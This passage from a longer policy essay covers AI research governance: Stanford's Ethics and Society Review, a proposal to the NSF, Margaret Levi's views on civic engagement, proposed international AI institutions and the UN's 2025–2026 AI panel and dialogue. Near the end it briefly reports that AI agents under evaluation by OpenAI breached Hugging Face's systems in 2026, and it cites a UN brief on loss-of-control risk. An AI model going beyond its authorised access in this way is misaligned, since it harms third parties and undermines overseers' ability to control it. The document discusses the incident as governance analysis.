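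Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many such changes would have happened anyway. The evaluators also had no record of researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants said they had applied to HAI partly because of the review. A third of the projects didn't answer the survey, and people who hope for another HAI grant have some reason to answer favorably. The study didn't follow projects long enough to find out whether teams kept their commitments or caused less harm. A stronger test would compare teams that received the panel's comments with teams that only wrote a statement, and have outsiders judge both sets of designs.

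### Advice to the National Science Foundation

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had helped to fund the ESR, asked for advice on research ethics. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when reviewing proposals, as the university–industry network UIDP explains in *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) replied that November with *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, a letter that Levi also signed. According to the letter, available from Stanford HAI (2024), the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals since 2020, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million.

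Bias was the most common risk, raised in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61% and worsening inequality at 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%. The categories differ from those of the first year, so the figures don't establish a trend.

One lesson was to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it. A tool for diagnosing cancer might help a doctor, but an insurer could use the same tool to deny claims. Most changes to the process, though, responded to complaints from the first year. Researchers had found it hard to criticise their own projects when starting from a nearly blank page, and many wrote about risks to study participants, which the IRB already covers. The revised instructions explain how this review differs from the IRB's and list common risks, each with an example of a principle and a commitment. The later template also includes questions, such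 as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

The panel's role also needed work. Panellists were used to refereeing papers, and some researchers felt that the comments picked at details of the statement or did not make clear how serious a concern was. The letter describes the panel's job as coaching, in which panellists ask targeted questions and explain why a risk may remain, so that researchers learn to spot similar problems in later projects.

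Sometimes neither the researchers nor the panel knew what a good answer would be. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the template's examples helped it realise that someone could use its algorithm to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the algorithm's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged it to go further. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help.

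The ESR's experience with such requests led to *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024). Levi was one of many co-authors of the paper, which focuses on biomedical research. According to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), its recommendations include restricting access to risky models, auditing their data and having protocols to stop work whose risks outweigh its benefits.

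The letter proposes that the NSF adopt a simpler arrangement than Stanford's. Applicants already write a statement on their project's "broader impacts", which covers its benefits to society, and they would discuss possible harms there as well. Reviewers would consider how much harm the project might do, whether it has a way to evaluate that harm, and whether the team is qualified to reduce it. The NSF could add one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel, which may take less time than setting up a separate process.

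Having NSF reviewers weigh possible harm while applicants are still competing for money would alter the incentives. At Stanford, HAI first chooses the projects it likes, and the ESR then tries to improve them. Under the NSF, applicants might play down risks, as they did in early ESR statements. One engineer interviewed in the first year also feared a system that added scientific merit and social good together in a single score. The letter discusses the extra time and expertise that reviewers would need, but not these objections.

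### The review in 2025 and 2026

The ESR is still part of HAI's main seed grant programme. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* call and its *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August, both included an ethics and society review. The 2026 call offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and required a one-page ESR statement. It also listed the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria, so Stanford may not strictly separate choosing projects from improving them either.

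The ESR's coverage is uneven even within HAI. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, a joint programme with the Hoover Institution, asks for an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs. The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR has received requests to look at individual projects outside HAI and has begun expanding into other areas of engineering and technology. The original gap persists at some other universities. Gold (2026) finds in *Pushing the Limits* that ethics policies often define environmental issues poorly, so energy-intensive computing research can go ahead without review of its environmental effects.

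### The ESR by Levi's own standards

Applying Levi's theory of government to a faculty panel is an inference, and the theory fits only loosely. But the ESR handles one of her central problems, free riding, quite well. Every team that wants HAI funding must go through the review, so a careful team doesn't lose time relative to a careless one in the same competition.

That leverage applies only to teams seeking money from the grant programme. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can still seek funding elsewhere, but this also lets teams avoid the review. If other funders adopted the model, the review would be harder to avoid, which would weaken the argument about academic freedom. They acknowledge this and suggest publishing clear principles for the panel's decisions, but leave open how much mitigation is enough.

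HAI also has less leverage over researchers once it has paid out a grant. The ESR team planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual reports, which would at least show whether a project had changed. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't list the ESR commitments among the required topics. Levi's reasoning about taxpayers suggests that if nobody checks whether researchers keep their commitments, those who do have little assurance that others will too.

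The review does better on procedural fairness, because researchers receive reasons, can answer them, and sometimes persuade the panel. The panel asked one team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researchers explained that living near an ice sheet didn't make those communities' sea level change more than anyone else's, and the panel accepted this. The researcher who told the story valued dealing with people who listened, much as the taxpayers in Levi's work respond to officials who don't treat them as cheats. However, the panel doesn't share its concern scores, which makes it harder for researchers to know how worried it is. The authors also want to test whether different panellists would give the same proposal similar feedback.

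Engagement is the weakest part. The panel speaks for people whom AI may harm, but its members are academics, with a few university staff. Bernstein and colleagues propose that a cross-section of the campus's respected faculty should decide what is ethical. That may satisfy researchers, but it gives a tenant or a schoolteacher no particular reason to accept the result. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation and including them a next step. By 2024 the panel was identifying the exclusion of affected communities as a risk in 26% of HAI projects, a criticism that also applies to the panel.

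The ESR doesn't cover company research, which includes most work on advanced AI. Levi has said the team is eager to work with firms, and Bernstein and colleagues report interest from industry. They argue that a company would protect its reputation and get ahead of regulation by adopting the review, and suggest that it could tie the review to hiring staff or interns instead of to grants. But a company's managers would be judging advice that could delay their own product, whereas HAI doesn't sell the products of the research it funds. A panel inside a company would therefore need more independence than the Stanford panel has, and probably an outside body with the power to require the review.

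## Who has a say in governing AI

The ESR's faculty panel and Amodei's proposed law share a weakness by Levi's standards, because both leave decisions to experts and officials. In the 2022 essay, Levi calls engagement the "second and equally important task" of government. She wants institutions that let people obtain and challenge information, and so form realistic beliefs about the world and their ability to act in it. This requires more than a consultation, which mostly collects opinions people already have.

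One of Levi's examples is Ebola in West Africa. Paying attention to local customs as well as the disease helped reduce the outbreak, because families could then bury their dead without getting sick. She grants that engaging with a community can also make a policy less effective, since officials may have to give something up to respect its norms.

### Lotteries, budgets and voting experiments

In the 2022 interview with Carroll, Levi described several experiments in giving citizens more say. In a legislature chosen by lottery, much like a military draft, ordinary people would serve for perhaps two years. They would have to learn the issues and work out where expertise is useful. In participatory budgeting, residents help decide the part of a public budget that affects their community. Levi also mentioned digital tools that give people a voice, the radical voting methods advocated by the economist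 Glen Weyl, and the philosopher Hélène Landemore's work on involving many more people in writing constitutions.

She called all of these worth considering and said she wasn't advocating any of them. Her own work is about fixing existing democracies, though she accepts that they may prove unfixable.

Levi was talking about democracy in general. In AI, a lottery-chosen body would suit some questions better than others. Twelve randomly chosen people can't establish whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but they could hear from experts on that and then judge how much risk a society should accept. Levi raised with Carroll a related concern, dating back to John Stuart Mill, that extending the vote without improving education may produce a worse electorate. A lottery partly addresses this by giving a small group time to learn, but everyone else learns nothing from it and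 has one more body to trust.

Levi is also writing a book on political equality with the economist Tim Besley and the political scientist Pablo Beramendi. She uses "political equality" to mean that institutions take people's voices seriously and limit how much influence money can buy. Influence is especially unequal in AI, where a few companies have both the money and most of the knowledge about their own models. An assembly that could only offer advice would have far less power than the dockworkers, who could stop a ship.

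Levi suggested to Carroll that reform should probably start with smaller issues or organisations, where people already have some interests in common. She mentioned schools, and the organiser Marshall Ganz's work with American mayors who disagree about almost everything. A school board's choice of AI tutoring software might be a more promising start than a national assembly on superintelligence.

### Digital collaboration and its limits

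Levi's most detailed work on new democratic procedures is *Democratic Societal Collaboration in a Whitewater World* (Lee, Levi and Brown, 2021), a chapter in the book *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*. A "whitewater" world is one in which shocks such as pandemics and job losses come so often that people must constantly learn new skills. The chapter isn't about governing AI, and it discusses automation mainly as a cause of the changing job market. Levi discussed the book with Lucy Bernholz and Rob Reich at Stanford HAI's *AI and Democracy* (2021), a panel held on 8 April. The panel's announced subject was how digital tools have changed the way citizens take part in democratic government, not AI.

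The chapter argues that people should use such tools to solve public problems together and gain civic and professional skills in the process. Its model is the dockworkers' unions, whose members already knew one another. Lee and his co-authors ask whether people who may never meet could build the same solidarity.

They borrow from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can often manage shared pastures or fisheries better than states or markets. But they think her model depends on fairly similar people sharing a local resource, and they want a group to consider both its own members and the outsiders it has obligations to. An AI company's users are one such group, since their choices can affect people who don't use the product.

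Lee and his co-authors compare several organisations:

- MoveOn began in 1998 as an online petition about the Clinton impeachment. It got many people to sign, give money and vote, but at first they hardly interacted. Its Australian counterpart, GetUp, built local groups too, though both tend to attract people on the left.
- Safecast began after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when Geiger counters had sold out and radiation data were patchy. Its founders called a meeting within a month, and a team then built a working car-mounted detector in a week. Volunteers collected readings for a public map. Safecast took no side on nuclear energy, so governments, churches and businesses could all work with it.
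- Code for America, founded in 2009, sends technologists to help government agencies. They make it easier to claim benefits, for example, or to pay off parking fines that keep someone from getting a job. This work is more complex than collecting readings and needs staff, year-long fellows and close contact with officials.

These cases are good evidence that digital tools can help strangers do useful public work, but weaker evidence that the work makes people feel responsible for one another. The authors say only that the empathy developed at Code for America "may well prove" to have this effect. In an early project to build software for refugees, 85% of the volunteers would have taken part even if they were only re-creating existing websites, so many had presumably come for the training. The volunteers later asked for tasks they had previously avoided. The authors see this as a sign of a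 growing community of fate, but the volunteers may simply have become more confident.

Safecast is the closest parallel to AI, because outsiders measured a hazard when official information was inadequate. Volunteers could similarly record a city chatbot's errors, but they couldn't test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities unless the company gave them access. Safecast also relied on founders with unusual expertise and contacts, and the chapter warns that complex software can empower some people at others' expense. It calls for institutions that recognise specialised knowledge but leave ultimate power with the public, "via the vote".

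### Four proposed international institutions

A national vote can't bind a developer in another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers which international bodies might help. Levi was one of eleven co-authors, and the paper doesn't list their individual contributions, so its conclusions can't be attributed to her alone. Three of the others worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one as a contractor for OpenAI. That gave the group inside knowledge, but also ties to companies that these bodies would oversee.

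The paper starts from four problems. Societies that could benefit most from AI may lack the infrastructure or training to use it. Inconsistent national rules can slow its spread. Misuse and accidents cross borders, so a country with good rules can still be harmed by bad rules elsewhere. And governments that see AI as a source of geopolitical power have a reason to regulate it too little.

Ho and colleagues identify eight functions for international bodies. The scientific functions are supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing advanced AI and widening access to it. The regulatory functions are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. The paper groups these functions into four models, which new or existing organisations could adopt.

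| Institution | Purpose | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International bodies for civil aviation and atomic energy | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to take part; deciding which systems to cover |
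| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and give underserved societies access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology; missing infrastructure and skills |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together for large-scale safety work | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from developers |

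Ho and colleagues want the commission to have broad geographic representation in its main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. If legitimacy matters most, they suggest copying the IPCC, where governments and scientists approve key documents line by line but can make only changes that fit the underlying scientific report. An AI commission would be more exposed to political pressure because it would have less science to rely on. The IPCC assessment they cite drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively.

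### Why states and companies would comply

The governance organisation would depend on states adopting its standards. Some might do so willingly. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, follow its standards because they think it is in their interest. A tougher incentive would be for states to restrict AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions, much as they keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the international aviation body. A company would then lose foreign customers if its government fell short of the standards, which would give it a commercial reason to accept regulation at home. Ho and colleagues also suggest reserving computing resources or the collaborative's AI for states that take part.

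Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to intrusive inspections of large data centres. Inspections would address the worry behind contingent consent, that others are cheating, but they are harder to agree on because states fear exposing their secrets. The paper suggests that automated monitoring might check large training runs without revealing them, but it acknowledges that states often fail to agree on verification, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

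Membership of the other two bodies might have to be restricted. The collaborative might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept its rules. The US and British governments, AI developers and civil society groups would probably start the safety project, and other countries would join later so that its research gained worldwide recognition. Developers have a reason to hold back, since researchers with enough access could copy their models.

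Ho and colleagues say it is unclear which procedures for the governance organisation would be both legitimate and effective. A club of like-minded states could make decisions more easily, but it might find other countries harder to recruit.

### What the United Nations has built

By late 2026 the United Nations had a body much like the proposed commission. UN News (2026) traces it to a group of experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The UN's advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

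The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were selected from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory of the 2023 paper, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, academics and civil society. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) welcomed the requirement for geographic and gender balance, but noted that travel costs and visa rules could exclude people from meetings in Geneva and New York.

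The panel differs from the IPCC in ways that affect its legitimacy. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A plenary of all member states sets the IPCC's rules, whereas the AI panel's chairs and vice-chairs must write their own. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he isn't neutral in that dispute. But his point about procedure stands, because outsiders can't judge whether a body follows fair rules until those rules exist.

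The panel's independence from companies had wide support, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The panel would lose expertise if it excluded such people, but their membership gives governments and the public a reason to ask who checks for conflicts of interest.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. Guterres told the meeting that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Participants called for adaptive rules, international cooperation and protection of human rights, which are easy to support in general terms.

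McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political choice, however rigorous the science that follows. This criticism also bears on the 2023 proposals. Ho and colleagues wanted a buffer between experts and politicians, but a buffer doesn't settle who should choose the questions. Levi's idea of engagement would give affected people a part in choosing them.

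McNeil's second objection is that wider access can deepen dependence. A country may build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel's proposed Global AI Fund could have this effect if technology companies supplied much of the money, computing power or expertise. The same objection would apply to the 2023 collaborative, which might obtain its AI by contracting with leading developers. Mills reports that China is advocating more open-source cooperation with developing countries. A country that can run and modify a model itself would depend less on the model's developer, though it would still need chips.

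States are divided over the UN's role. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution affirming that role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Fewer than half of the states recorded were in favour, and the draft would still need the full Assembly's approval. The United States' objection carries more weight than its single vote because several of the leading developers are based there. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can force companies or governments to comply.

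### Fast experts and slow consent

A small expert body can move quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment on 21 September, in an advance unedited version. By comparison, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The panel announced its main finding in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. Oweke points out that the panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments could not delay the September brief by demanding changes, but none had committed itself to the findings.

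Waiting for everyone to agree is also dangerous. A UN scientific panel warned in its preliminary report that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Using different procedures for different documents could ease the conflict. Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups publish quick reports as preliminary drafts, while an advisory council reviewed the main annual report. The council could record its comments without delaying an urgent warning.

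Binding rules are harder, because a country can ignore a report it dislikes but may lose trade or access to technology if it rejects a standard. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of states with leading developers or relevant expertise might deal with urgent risks first, and that wider membership matters more for long-term consensus. Excluded states would have good reason to resent standards set without them. A small group could limit that resentment by giving its first rules an expiry date and letting a wider membership renegotiate them, although its members would be reluctant to give up their advantage.

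Even a renegotiation among all 193 members would be between governments, so citizens would have a say only where their own government listened to them.
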